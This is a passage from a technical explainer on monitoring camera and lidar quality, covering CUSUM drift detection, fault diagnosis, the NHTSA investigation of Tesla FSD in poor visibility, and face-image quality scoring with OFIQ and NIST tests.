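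CUSUM has worked well in simulations with medical images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) simulated a hospital that takes 100 chest images a day. After a month, the share of images that were not chest X-rays rose from at most 1% to between 2% and 4%. CUSUM on the daily average detected this the same day. The three-standard-deviation rule struggled to detect it but was good at finding single wrong images. When children's X-rays entered a stream of adult ones, CUSUM reacted quickly but had raised false alarms beforehand. These were all changes in content, so the results don't show how well CUSUM detects a failing scanner.

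The two approaches can work together. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of recorded coughs and speech that applied CUSUM to a series of MMD values.

### Neighbouring frames repeat each other

Correlation between readings makes all these figures too optimistic. Bourazas gives an example in which CUSUM should raise a false alarm once every 200 readings. If each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, it raises one every 38 readings, because low readings tend to follow one another. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem for future work.

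In video the correlation is much higher. If it is $\varphi$ between neighbouring frames and fades by the same factor with each further frame, $n$ frames tell an operator about as much about the average score as

$$n\,\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}$$

independent readings. With $\varphi = 0.99$, the 1,800 frames in a minute are worth about nine. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that treats them as 1,800 readings would report a gap of 0.05 as significant, although two sets of nine readings routinely differ by far more than that.

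The simplest remedy is to use fewer frames. At $\varphi = 0.99$, frames ten seconds apart have a correlation of only 0.05. With one reading every ten seconds, $k = 0.5$ and $h = 7.2$, CUSUM gives about one false alarm a day and detects a drop of one standard deviation in two and a half minutes. This delay is too long for emergency braking but short enough for sending a car to be cleaned.

Bourazas describes another remedy, which is to predict each reading from the previous one and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors. This works poorly for video because a lasting drop in the readings soon becomes part of the prediction. At $\varphi = 0.99$, a drop of one standard deviation then shifts the errors by only 0.07 of their own standard deviation.

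Shuffling tests need similar care. Roschewitz and colleagues kept the four images from each mammography examination together when they shuffled, because separating them would produce too many false alarms. For a road camera, the equivalent is to shuffle whole drives.

Real scores also don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the operator may prefer to set $h$ by experiment. *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) does this for a related rule on a production line. It resamples images from normal operation, with rotated and mirrored copies, and chooses the alarm level that gives the desired interval between false alarms. Resampling whole drives would preserve the correlation between frames.

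### Dirty lens or new scene

An alarm shows that the scores have changed but not why, as Zamzmi and colleagues stress about their own method. Medical researchers draw a distinction much like the one between quality shift and content shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses the term acquisition shift for a change in how a scanner records the same anatomy, and treats a change in the patients separately. Mistaking the cause can lead to the wrong fix. In simulated data streams, *What Changed?* (2026) found that several common detectors responded to harmless input changes with an alarm that implied the model needed retraining.

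The first check is whether a change in the mix of scenes explains the change in the average score. Suppose a clean camera averages 120 on streets and 40 in tunnels. If tunnels made up 10% of the reference period and 40% of this week, the average would fall from 112 to 88 without any fault. Weighting the reference averages by this week's proportions also gives 88, so the change in scenes explains the whole drop. If this week's average were 70, the remaining 18 points would need another cause.

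Roschewitz and colleagues automate this for disease. They estimate how common the disease is in the new images, resample the reference to match, and repeat the test. They attribute the original difference to the disease rate if it disappears and to the images if it remains. This can fail because the estimate comes from the classifier's own outputs, which a new scanner can also change. In driving, a dirty lens could make a scene classifier mistake streets for tunnels, and matching the reference to those labels would then hide the fault. It is safer to identify tunnels from a map and the car's position.

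A more varied mix of scenes can trigger false CUSUM alarms even if the average score stays the same. Bourazas calculates that doubling the standard deviation shortens the interval between false alarms from 200 readings to about 15.

Checking sharpness and noise together narrows down the cause further. The table applies when the sharpness score is corrected for noise and the noise estimate comes from still frames or calibration.

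| Sharpness | Noise | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls | steady | defocus, grease, fog or a plainer scene | known target or second camera |
| falls | rises | poor light, with a longer exposure and higher sensitivity | camera settings |
| falls | falls | mud with fixed settings, or stronger smoothing or compression | brightness and software version |
| steady | rises | hot or failing sensor | covered pixels |
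| rises | steady | busier scene | place and time |
| rises | rises | sharpening by software | halos along edges |

With a noise estimate from a single image, the last two rows become hard to tell apart, because texture raises the estimate too.

A known target can resolve the most important ambiguity, which is in the first row. If a car parks in front of the same printed checkerboard every night, in the same light and at the same distance, a change in the scene can't explain a drop in the score. A fall in the variance of the Laplacian from 162 to 18 then means that the edges have become about three times as wide. *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026) uses a checkerboard to rate lenses and measures both the overall level of damage and how it varies across the frame. On a car, that variation would help to distinguish a local smear from a general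 loss of focus.

While the car is moving, the operator can fall back on comparing the camera with a second one that has the same view, or on correcting the score for scene content, both described earlier. If all the cameras on a car lose sharpness at the same time, fog is a more likely cause than dirt on every lens.

### Setting the alarm level by task loss

To find out how much damage is acceptable, an operator has to degrade labelled images in steps and record both the score and the model's errors, because statistical significance doesn't show this. Here is an invented result for a model that finds road signs.

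| Drop in sharpness, standard deviations | Signs missed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |

The operator can tolerate 5% but not 20%. The best CUSUM allowance is halfway between the drop to tolerate (one standard deviation) and the drop to catch (three), so $k = 2$. With $k = 0.5$, CUSUM would soon raise an alarm at the harmless drop. With $k = 2$, $h = 3.7$ and a reading every ten seconds, a steady drop of one standard deviation causes about one alarm a day. A drop of two takes about four minutes to detect, and a drop of three about 45 seconds.

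Such a table holds only for the kind of damage the operator tested. In the road images of Venkataramanan and colleagues, the detector did far better with oil on the lens than with poor focus, so a single sharpness threshold would be too strict for one fault or too lenient for the other. The operator may also want the alarm before the model fails, as with the car monitor in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026).

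The choice of signal depends on which errors matter. In Badea and colleagues' main test, the change in a classifier's average output probabilities best predicted how much less accurate those probabilities would become, but the distance between internal features was a better predictor of the loss of AUC.

When correct answers arrive later, the operator can monitor errors directly. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applies CUSUM to the share of cancers that a model detects. To check a model after an alarm with fewer labels, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell new images from reference images, having people label the images it ranks as most typical of the new data, and testing the model on those. In their experiments, this required labels for at most about 1% of the images.

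A low false-alarm rate takes a lot of footage to confirm. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) reports no false alarms in 9.09 hours of fault-free surveillance video. That is encouraging, but a monitor that averages eight false alarms a day would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time. The paper's monitor sends at most one alert per incident, so a long fault doesn't flood the operator with alerts. In one collection, it detected 67% of the faults it was designed for, such as a covered lens, and 1.6% of other faults.

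### Slow decay in the reference

Some faults develop so slowly that they become part of the reference. Optics in space, for example, gradually deteriorate under ultraviolet light, charged particles and dust, according to *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025).

Suppose haze on a lens lowers the sharpness score by 0.02 standard deviations a day, and the monitor compares each day's average with the previous 30 days. The reference is then 15.5 days old on average, so today's score is always about 0.31 standard deviations below it. That is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the cumulative sum doesn't tend to grow steadily. The score could fall by more than seven standard deviations in a year without an alarm. With a fixed reference from before the haze, the sum would pass 5 after about 47 days, ignoring random variation.

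Zamzmi and colleagues see alarm limits that can adapt to incoming data as an advantage. Adapting the limits reduces false alarms when the seasons change, but it also lets slow degradation go undetected. Ma and colleagues add only clean frames to their moving reference. This excludes frames from a covered lens, but it wouldn't exclude haze that builds up gradually, because each day's frames look almost as clean as the previous day's.

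A fixed reference doesn't adapt to normal changes, so one recorded in June won't fit the light in January. An operator can use a moving reference to catch sudden faults and a fixed one, matched for light and place, to catch slow ones. If the score on a known target jumps after routine lens cleaning, the earlier readings were already degraded and should not stay in the reference.

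## Monitoring cameras and lidar in cars

Pooling quality scores over minutes or days can show that a lens needs cleaning, but a car that drives into low sun or a cloud of dust may need a warning within a few seconds. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's cars give that warning in time.

### The Tesla investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises, and it relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver.

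NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. About 2.4 million vehicles had the system, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

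By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the cars have a defect and plans to analyse six more recent incidents.

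Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, because the update could have affected a crash without preventing it, and Tesla apparently expects that it would have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

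The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying all crashes with FSD consistently, and NHTSA believes these gaps may have led to under-reporting. Even with a complete count, calculating a failure rate would require knowing the distance driven in glare, fog and dust.

Most of what an engineer would want to know about the detector is not public. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detector, along with the thresholds and the number of training images with fog, glare or dust. It also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and what drawbacks those changes had. The detector has the same trade-off as any quality gate, because a threshold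 that prevents more needless braking usually lets more real faults through.

NHTSA also requested all the material underlying an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document's contents are not public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow scenario. The title doesn't show that Tesla considered removing radar a mistake.

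It is also unclear what Tesla meant by "direct photon-counting", a capability it said in April 2025 eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If it means the software reads the sensor's raw values, it could keep detail that later processing would clip to white. It couldn't restore detail where the sensor itself had reached its limit, and it wouldn't help much in dense fog, where little of the light from distant objects reaches the lens.

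Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and none has become public. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing in October. As of December 2026, there is no public sign of a recall or a decision to close the case.

### How much warning a driver needs

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car covers 60 metres before the driver brakes and another $30^2/(2 \times 7) = 64$ metres before it stops, so the driver needs a warning at least 124 metres before a stationary obstacle. If the warning comes one second before impact, the car hits the obstacle before the driver has reacted.

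The warning lead time is the interval between the alarm and the failure it warns about. NHTSA asked Tesla to break this interval down into how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how soon it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. A fast detector is of little use if the software waits for several more bad frames before alerting the driver.

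The driver also has to notice the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it had tested the effect on drivers. A silent alert annoys people less when it is wrong, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen can miss it. According to NHTSA, the reports on the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that poor visibility had impaired the system or that they had to intervene.

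### Why glare and fog are not simply blur

Fog lowers contrast and therefore the variance of the Laplacian, but it doesn't widen edges. If fog lets half the light through and replaces the other half with grey light of brightness 200, a sharp edge with pixel values 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 90 becomes 100, 100, 100, 145, 145, 145. Edge width and the re-blurring measure would give the foggy edge the same sharpness score as the clear one.

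Glare can raise a sharpness score, such as the variance of the Laplacian, while making a dark car harder to see. Stray light inside the lens adds about the same brightness to light and dark areas, so the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same, but the extra photons add shot noise. Suppose one grey level corresponds to 10 photons and a dark area has a value of 20, or 200 photons. Its noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 grey levels and adds 40 to the variance of the Laplacian. If glare adds 100 grey levels, the area receives 1,200 photons, the noise rises to 3.5 grey levels, and its contribution to the variance rises to 240.

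Stronger glare saturates the sensor. The area around the sun turns evenly white, with no detail or noise, and its rim may add a strong edge. Glare could therefore lower or raise the measured sharpness, which is a good reason to estimate different faults separately instead of relying on sharpness alone.

### One health score for twelve faults

*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, a preprint from May 2026 by Shiva Aher, does this with a neural network. From a single image, the network estimates the severity of 12 faults: fog, rain, snow, low light, motion blur, defocus, glare, dark corners, sensor noise, wrong exposure, JPEG compression and something on the lens. Each severity $s_i$ runs from 0 to 1. The Global Sensor Health Index combines them as a product of powers:

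$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12} (1 - s_i)^{e_i}$$

The exponent $e_i$ determines how strongly a fault affects the index. An index of 0.9 or more means "healthy", 0.6 to 0.9 "degraded" and less than 0.6 "critical". The table shows the result when one fault has severity 0.3 and the others are absent.

| Fault | Exponent | Index at severity 0.3 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens occlusion | 1.84 | $0.7^{1.84} = 0.52$ | critical |
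| Glare | 1.65 | 0.56 | critical |
| Motion blur or defocus | 1.54 | 0.58 | critical |
| Fog | 1.30 | 0.63 | degraded |
| JPEG compression | 0.76 | $0.7^{0.76} = 0.76$ | degraded |

If the image has both the occlusion and the compression, the index is 0.52 × 0.76, or 0.40.

Because the index is a product, one severe fault is enough to lower it. A completely covered lens reduces it to zero. If the index were one minus the average of the 12 severities, the covered lens would add only 1/12 to that average, and the score would still be 0.92, which counts as healthy.

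But small errors in the severity estimates also compound. The 12 exponents add up to 15, so if the network wrongly estimated a severity of 0.05 for every fault on a clean image, the index would be $0.95^{15} = 0.46$, which counts as critical. The formula remains sensitive to such errors even though the training penalises them in the product and the network has a second output that estimates the index directly.

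Aher trained the network on road photographs from KITTI, a driving dataset, with simulated faults, using estimated depth to make distant objects foggier than near ones. The index differed by 0.064 on average from the formula's value for the true severities. This error is modest, but the "healthy" range is only 0.1 wide, so an image with a true index of 0.95 could easily come out as "degraded". The error also measures agreement with the formula, whose exponents Aher seems to have set by judgement, so a small error doesn't by itself mean that the index matches the danger to the car.

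### Warning before the detector fails

To measure lead time, Aher raised the severity of each fault from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran the object detector YOLOv8 on the images. The monitor gave a warning when the index fell below 0.8. The detector counted as failing when its average precision had dropped by 20% from its value on clean images. The lead time is the difference between the severity at the warning and the severity at the failure.

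| Fault | Lead, in severity units |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.70 |
| Fog | 0.50 |
| Lens occlusion | 0.50 |
| Rain | 0.30 |
| Low light | 0.30 |
| Motion blur | 0.10 |

The average lead is 0.47, measured in units of severity, so the warning time in seconds depends on how fast the fault develops. If fog thickens steadily from 0 to 1 over ten minutes, a lead of 0.5 gives five minutes of warning. If a car enters a dust cloud that reaches full strength in two seconds, the same lead gives one second, and mud that hits the lens all at once gives no warning.

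The longest lead, 0.90, is also suspicious. Severity can't exceed 1, so the warning came at a severity of 0.1 or lower. At 0.1, the formula gives compression a healthy index of $0.9^{0.76} = 0.92$. The network must have reported less than 0.8, so at least part of this lead comes from an estimate that was too low.

A monitor that warned on every clean frame would have the longest possible lead time, so the reported lead time means little without a false-alarm rate on clean images, which the paper doesn't report. The monitor also gave warnings for the other five faults, including defocus and glare, although the detector never reached the failure point under any of them. Glare features in the crashes that NHTSA is investigating, so the simulated glare may have been too mild, or it may have hidden only a few objects close to the light source, which would hardly change an average over many images.

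The next table compares the index with other signals. PIQE, like BRISQUE and NIQE, is a no-reference score of how good an image looks. "Feature distance" is the distance between a network's internal features for the new image and those for clean road images.

| Signal | Correlation with detector performance | Average lead before failure |
|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.59 | none |
| NIQE | 0.73 | none |
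| PIQE | 0.72 | none |
| Detector's own confidence | 0.90 | none |
| Feature distance | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Global Sensor Health Index | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The general quality scores do worse than the index, in line with the earlier studies of single images. But the comparison favours the index in several ways. The index was trained on all 12 faults. Its correlation of 0.95 covers only the seven faults that made the detector fail. The separate correlations for those faults average 0.83, and the one for lens occlusion is only 0.25, so the 0.95 must come from a different way of pooling the data. The other scores' lack of early warning also depends on the chosen threshold. A stricter threshold for NIQE would have given earlier warnings, along with more false ones.

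The network also estimates how unreliable each part of the image is, and a car can use the resulting map to check individual objects. If half of a detected pedestrian's box has an uncertainty of 0.8 and the other half has none, the average is 0.4, so the object's reliability is 0.6. This helps only with objects that the detector has found. In some of the additional crashes that NHTSA describes, FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, so there would have been no box to check.

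The monitor learned from simulated weather, but it recognised fog, rain and snow in DAWN, a separate collection of real photographs, with a balanced accuracy of 84.2% without further training. This is encouraging, although recognising snow is easier than judging how much it impairs a detector, and DAWN has no labels for camera health.

The simulation also leaves out conditions that matter on the road, such as dead pixels, a passing wiper and slow ageing. It combines at most two faults in one image and never pairs extreme glare with severe darkness, although oncoming headlights at night produce both. Aher lists most of these limits and presents the index as an addition to other safety checks. The paper has a single author and had not passed peer review when it appeared, so the results need an independent test with real faults.

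### Broken and covered lenses

A German project tested real lens damage on public roads. *VALISENS* (Wan, Keen and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's system, which combines cameras, thermal cameras, lidar and radar on cars and at the roadside. In one experiment, the team ran a YOLO-family detector on images taken through a clear lens, a broken lens, and a lens partly covered by a leaf. Mean average precision (mAP) is average precision averaged across object classes.

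| Lens | Images | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 0.65 |
| Broken | 50 | 0.54 |
| Partly covered by a leaf | 51 | 0.28 |

The leaf cut the score by more than half. The gap between the clear and the broken lens was smaller and could partly reflect differences in traffic, because with so few images, a few more or fewer distant pedestrians can noticeably change the average. The experiment also tested only one broken lens and one kind of covering. But because the fault was physically on the lens, the images include any stray light and soft shadows that a simulation might miss.

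Wan and colleagues trained a separate network to classify the fault, such as dirt, ice, condensation, bad weather or a defective sensor. They used recordings from reliability tests, public driving datasets and faults they produced deliberately. Of the four models they compared, ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 97.2%, but they chose MViT, at 96.7%, because it worked better on datasets it wasn't trained on. That choice is sensible because a network can score well just by recognising the camera if most of the fog images come from one camera and most of the dirty-lens images come from another.

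An accuracy of 96.7% is still too low to act on single frames, because at 30 frames a second it means about 59 wrong results a minute.

Wan and colleagues also looked for slow damage. They put cameras through cycles of heat and cold that imitate years of use. The first tests showed no significant gradual loss of sharpness, so they focused the monitor on faults that appear suddenly or come from outside. The result is somewhat reassuring about heat and cold, but it doesn't rule out haze from scratches or dirt, and they cite other work in which automotive cameras did lose sharpness.

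### Telling dirt from the scene

A monitor that compares frames over time can use the fact that dirt stays in the same place in the image while the street moves past. Suppose a patch of mud lets through a fraction $t$ of the light. If a pixel's brightness would normally vary with a standard deviation of $v$ during a drive, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the pixel under the mud varies by

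$$\sqrt{t^2 v^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $t = 0.1$, $v = 40$ and $\sigma = 2$, this is 4.5 grey levels, while the clean pixels around the patch vary by about 40. The difference is easy to see, and the pattern also shows the patch's shape.

Parts of the image blocked by dirt on the lens change little during a drive, but so do parts showing the car's bonnet or a clear sky. The monitor therefore has to compare the variation in each area with a map recorded when the lens was clean. It can distinguish a splash of mud from a tunnel because mud reduces variation in one patch, while a tunnel reduces it across most of the frame. A thin, even film of grease is harder to detect this way because it has no outline and lets most of the variation through.

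The method also takes five minutes, because it needs 30 readings taken ten seconds apart. A single-frame network such as those of Aher or Wan and colleagues can respond at once, but it is more likely to mistake a dark lorry for dirt. For this reason, Aher suggests adding information from earlier frames. A car could use a single-frame network to decide when to slow down and the slower method to decide whether to run the lens washer. If the patch disappears after washing, it was on the lens.

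### What a lidar measures

A lidar sends out short pulses of laser light, usually infrared, and measures how long each takes to return. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so the surface that reflected it is 30 metres away. Each return gives a point with a distance and an intensity, the strength of the returning light. A monitor can track the number of points, their intensity and their maximum distance.

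For a surface that is wider than the beam, the returning signal is roughly

$$P = K\,\frac{\rho\,T^2}{r^2}\,e^{-2\alpha r}$$

where $r$ is the distance, $\rho$ is the share of light that the surface reflects, and $K$ depends on the laser and the receiver. $T$ is the share of light that the sensor's window lets through. It enters squared because the light passes through the window on the way out and again on the way back. The last factor is the loss in fog or rain, and $\alpha$ is larger in denser fog.

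A dirty window that passes half the light each way reduces every lidar return to a quarter of its strength. If the clean sensor can just detect a surface at 200 metres, the dirty one can detect it only up to 100 metres, because in clear air the signal falls with the square of the distance. At 50 metres, the dirty sensor still receives four times the signal required for detection, compared with 16 times when clean.

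The fault may therefore leave the number of points unchanged. In a narrow street where every surface is within 100 metres and reflects at least as well as this one, the sensor returns as many points as before, although its range has halved. The intensity has already fallen to a quarter, so it gives an earlier warning. Some sensors correct the intensity for distance before reporting it, so the monitor must be configured for the version it receives.

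### Fog, rain or a dirty window

Fog weakens the signal from distant surfaces much more than from near ones. If visibility is 100 metres, meaning that 5% of an object's contrast remains at that distance, $\alpha$ is about 0.03 per metre. Assuming the fog weakens infrared light about as much as visible light, the returning signal, relative to that of a clean sensor in clear air, is as follows.

| Distance | Dirty window that passes half the light | Clean window in fog |
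|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 25% | 55% |
| 25 m | 25% | 22% |
| 50 m | 25% | 5% |
| 100 m | 25% | 0.2% |

At 25 metres, the effects of a dirty window and this fog look almost the same. Comparing several distances distinguishes them, because the dirty window removes the same share of the signal at every distance, while fog removes more as distance grows. In this fog, the sensor's range would fall from 200 metres to about 48.

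The droplets also reflect some light, so the lidar may report points in empty air close to the car. The total number of points can then be misleading. If fog removes 25,000 distant points out of 60,000 and adds 20,000 false ones nearby, the total drops by only 8%. A monitor should measure how the points are spread over distance.

Rain usually weakens the lidar beam less than fog does, but it creates scattered false points, and drops on the sensor's window can bend or block individual beams. A wet road also reflects much of the light away from the car, so the road surface may disappear from the data even if the window is clean. Wan and colleagues cite measurements of lidar blockage (Trierweiler and colleagues, 2019) and of weather effects (Linnhoff and colleagues, 2022). They also cite Kettelgerdes and colleagues (2024), who use the noise in lidar data to identify the weather.

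### An empty road looks like a blocked sensor

A lidar gets no return from a pulse aimed at the open sky, or from one that something absorbs at the sensor's window. If the lidar sits two metres above a flat road, a beam pointing 10 degrees downwards hits the road 11 metres away. A beam pointing 1 degree downwards hits it 115 metres away, at such a shallow angle that dark asphalt may send back too little light to detect. Beams that point upwards return from buildings in a city but not from an open plain, so the lidar can lose a large share of its points when the car leaves the city, even if it has no fault.

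The lidar beams that hit the road close to the car are the best reference because the road almost always reflects them. If they still return at their usual intensity, missing points farther away probably mean an empty road. If they weaken in dry weather, the sensor's window is the more likely cause. This check covers only the part of the window those beams pass through, so dirt on the upper half needs another test.

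A blocked part of the lidar's window leaves a gap in the returns that stays in the same direction relative to the sensor as the car turns, while a gap caused by an open field shifts. Dirt can also reflect the pulse straight back, so returns from almost zero distance are good evidence of blockage, provided that the sensor reports them instead of discarding everything too close to be a real object.

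### Using a second sensor

A camera can settle many of these cases. If its image shows a wall where the lidar gets no points, the lidar is probably at fault. If the lidar detects a wall but the camera image is nearly black, that suggests a camera fault. FSD relies only on cameras, so it can't check them against another kind of sensor.

Combining two sensors doesn't always improve results. Wan and colleagues combined ordinary and thermal cameras to detect pedestrians and measured average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the thermal camera raised the score from 49.85 to 53.26 at night but lowered it from 63.02 to 59.93 by day, although the combination found more of the pedestrians in both cases. A health monitor could help by giving the thermal camera more weight when the ordinary one has too little light.

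Comparing a camera with a lidar works best when the two fail for different reasons. Darkness hardly affects a lidar, which supplies its own light, and mud on the camera may not cover the lidar's window. Dense fog weakens both, so both can show an empty road when there is a car ahead. Radar works better in bad weather, but even without it the car can slow down until it can stop within the distance its sensors still cover.

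## Quality checks before face recognition and eye screening

A car has to act on whatever its sensors deliver, but a border officer or nurse can often retake a photograph. Face recognition and eye screening systems therefore check image quality first and reject poor images before they reach the model. Each rejection delays the traveller or patient, and a strict check rejects many images that would have worked.

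### Usefulness for matching

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and computes how similar two lists are. It reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. A false non-match occurs when the similarity between two photographs of the same person falls below that threshold.

Biometrics researchers distinguish between the character of a face (features such as scars), the fidelity with which the image records it, and the image's utility, or how much it helps the system recognise the person. *FaceOracle* (2025) defines face image quality assessment in terms of utility. A portrait with soft light and a turned head may look better than a passport photograph but match less well.

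*A Deep Insight Into Measuring Face Image Utility* (2022) compared 25 general and face-specific quality measures on three face image collections. Learned general measures were clearly related to an image's utility for recognition, even without training on faces. Single hand-designed features were unstable and did much worse than the face-specific measures.

A match depends on two photographs, but a utility score describes only one. A perfect new photograph of a traveller may still fail to match a passport picture that is nine years old.

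### The ISO standard and OFIQ

ISO/IEC 29794-5:2025, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5*, specifies how software should measure the quality of a single face image. Its reference implementation, OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), grew out of a German government project aimed at border control. *Facial Metrics for EES (EESFM)* (Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the available methods for that project.

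The software reports an overall score, called the unified quality score, and separate component scores, all from 0 to 100. Components cover faults in the capture, such as poor sharpness, and in the pose or expression, such as an open mouth. The measures that software must compute depend on the use:

| Measure | Photo for an ID document | Enrolment in a database | Immediate recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
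| Overall score | required | required | required |
| Distance between the eyes | required | required | required |
| Mouth closed | required | required | optional |
| Sharpness | required | optional | optional |
| Under- and over-exposure | optional | optional | optional |
| Motion blur | optional | optional | optional |

The term "required" applies only to the calculation. The standard sets no pass marks, according to eu-LISA's *OFIQ*, a set of answers from the EU agency that runs the bloc's large border databases. A separate technical report is meant to recommend some. Until then, two offices that follow the standard can use different pass marks and so reject different photographs.

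The developers chose a version of MagFace for the overall score, as slides from the project show (Tams, 2023). MagFace is a face recognition network trained to represent each face as a list of numbers that is longer, in the geometric sense, when the face is easier to recognise. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so they could represent the same person, but their lengths are 5 and 10, so the second photograph would get the higher quality score.

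This score should be relevant to matching because it comes from a recognition network's features, but a photographer can't tell from a low score what to change. The components show what to change, and *Face Image Quality Assessment*, an overview of the project, describes them as a source of feedback during capture.

### How OFIQ scores sharpness

According to eu-LISA, the sharpness component is a classifier trained on features from three filters: the Laplacian, the Sobel kernels used in Tenengrad, and a "mean-diff" filter based on differences from a local average. Biometix, which documents the software's outputs, identifies the classifier as a random forest. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features.

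Combining filters could help with noise. In the earlier example with one edge, the Laplacian score divided by the Tenengrad score is 0.06 for the sharp edge and 0.01 for the blurred one, but 0.83 for pure white noise. A tree can use that difference to separate noise from detail if its training photographs included noisy ones.

Smooth skin, like a plastered wall, has little fine detail, so a sharp photograph of it may still score low. eu-LISA was asked whether young people with smooth skin would score lower than older people with marked skin. The agency replied that the measure uses more than the Laplacian, but this doesn't settle the question because all three filters respond to fine detail. Comparing the scores of equally sharp photographs of people of different ages would settle it.

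### The error-versus-discard curve

To test whether a quality score predicts failed matches, researchers discard the lowest-scoring photographs and recompute the error rate on the rest. Plotting that rate against the share of photographs discarded gives the error-versus-discard curve.

Suppose 1,000 comparisons, each between photographs of the same person, include 50 that fail to match, a failure rate of 5%. Discarding 100 comparisons at random removes about five failures and leaves about 45 in 900, which is still 5%. A perfect quality score would rank all 50 failures lowest, so discarding the 50 lowest-scoring comparisons would reduce the rate to zero. A useful but imperfect score might catch 25 failures among 100 discards. This would reduce the rate to 25/900, or 2.8%, but also discard 75 comparisons that would have matched.

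Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, gives a smaller example:

| Quality score | Similarity score | Matched? |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.97 | yes |
| 94 | 0.91 | yes |
| 74 | 0.60 | no |
| 68 | 0.85 | yes |
| 57 | 0.81 | yes |
| 32 | 0.72 | no |
| 29 | 0.90 | yes |
| 27 | 0.57 | no |

Three of the eight comparisons fail, a rate of 38%. Discarding the photograph with the lowest quality score, 27, reduces the rate to 29%. The next photograph, at 29, was usable, so discarding it raises the rate to 33%. Discarding the one at 32 reduces it to 20%. A perfect quality score would have brought the rate to zero after these three discards, but this one takes six because the photograph in the last failed comparison scored 74.

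The curve counts only false non-matches, not strangers whom the system wrongly accepts. It also depends on the recognition system, so *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)*, from BSI, the German federal office behind the project, describes tests with several open-source and commercial systems.

### NIST's results for overall scores

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of quality software on images that the developers never see. In the main test, 15 accurate recognition algorithms compare webcam photographs taken on arrival at airports with good visa-style photographs of the same people. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*, with results updated in March 2025, sets the matching threshold so that 1% of comparisons fail, then discards the webcam photographs with the worst 1% and 5% of quality scores. With ideal scores,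 discarding the worst 1% would eliminate all the failures, but the software doesn't always give low scores to the images that fail.

The scores reduce errors proportionally more when only the 0.5% least recognisable images count as failures than when the worst 5% do. This is a weakness in a quality check, because a border officer can usually spot clearly unusable photographs without software and would benefit most from help with the borderline ones.

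Yang's chart for a 5% starting error rate includes three submissions from Secunet, the company that developed OFIQ's algorithms. The one that OFIQ adopted has the lowest curve of the three, but its error rate is still above 2% after it discards 10% of the photographs. In 1,000 comparisons, 50 would fail at the start, and at least 18 of those failures would remain after 100 photographs were discarded. At most 32 of the discarded photographs would therefore have been failures, and at least 68 would have matched.

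A second test compares photographs from kiosks with the airport webcam images. The kiosk set has more very poor images, with varied poses, lighting and backgrounds, and NIST discards 20% of them. When only a small share of images is discarded, more errors generally remain than in the airport test. A threshold chosen at a staffed desk may therefore work poorly at a kiosk, even in the same airport.

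### Blur, compression and motion

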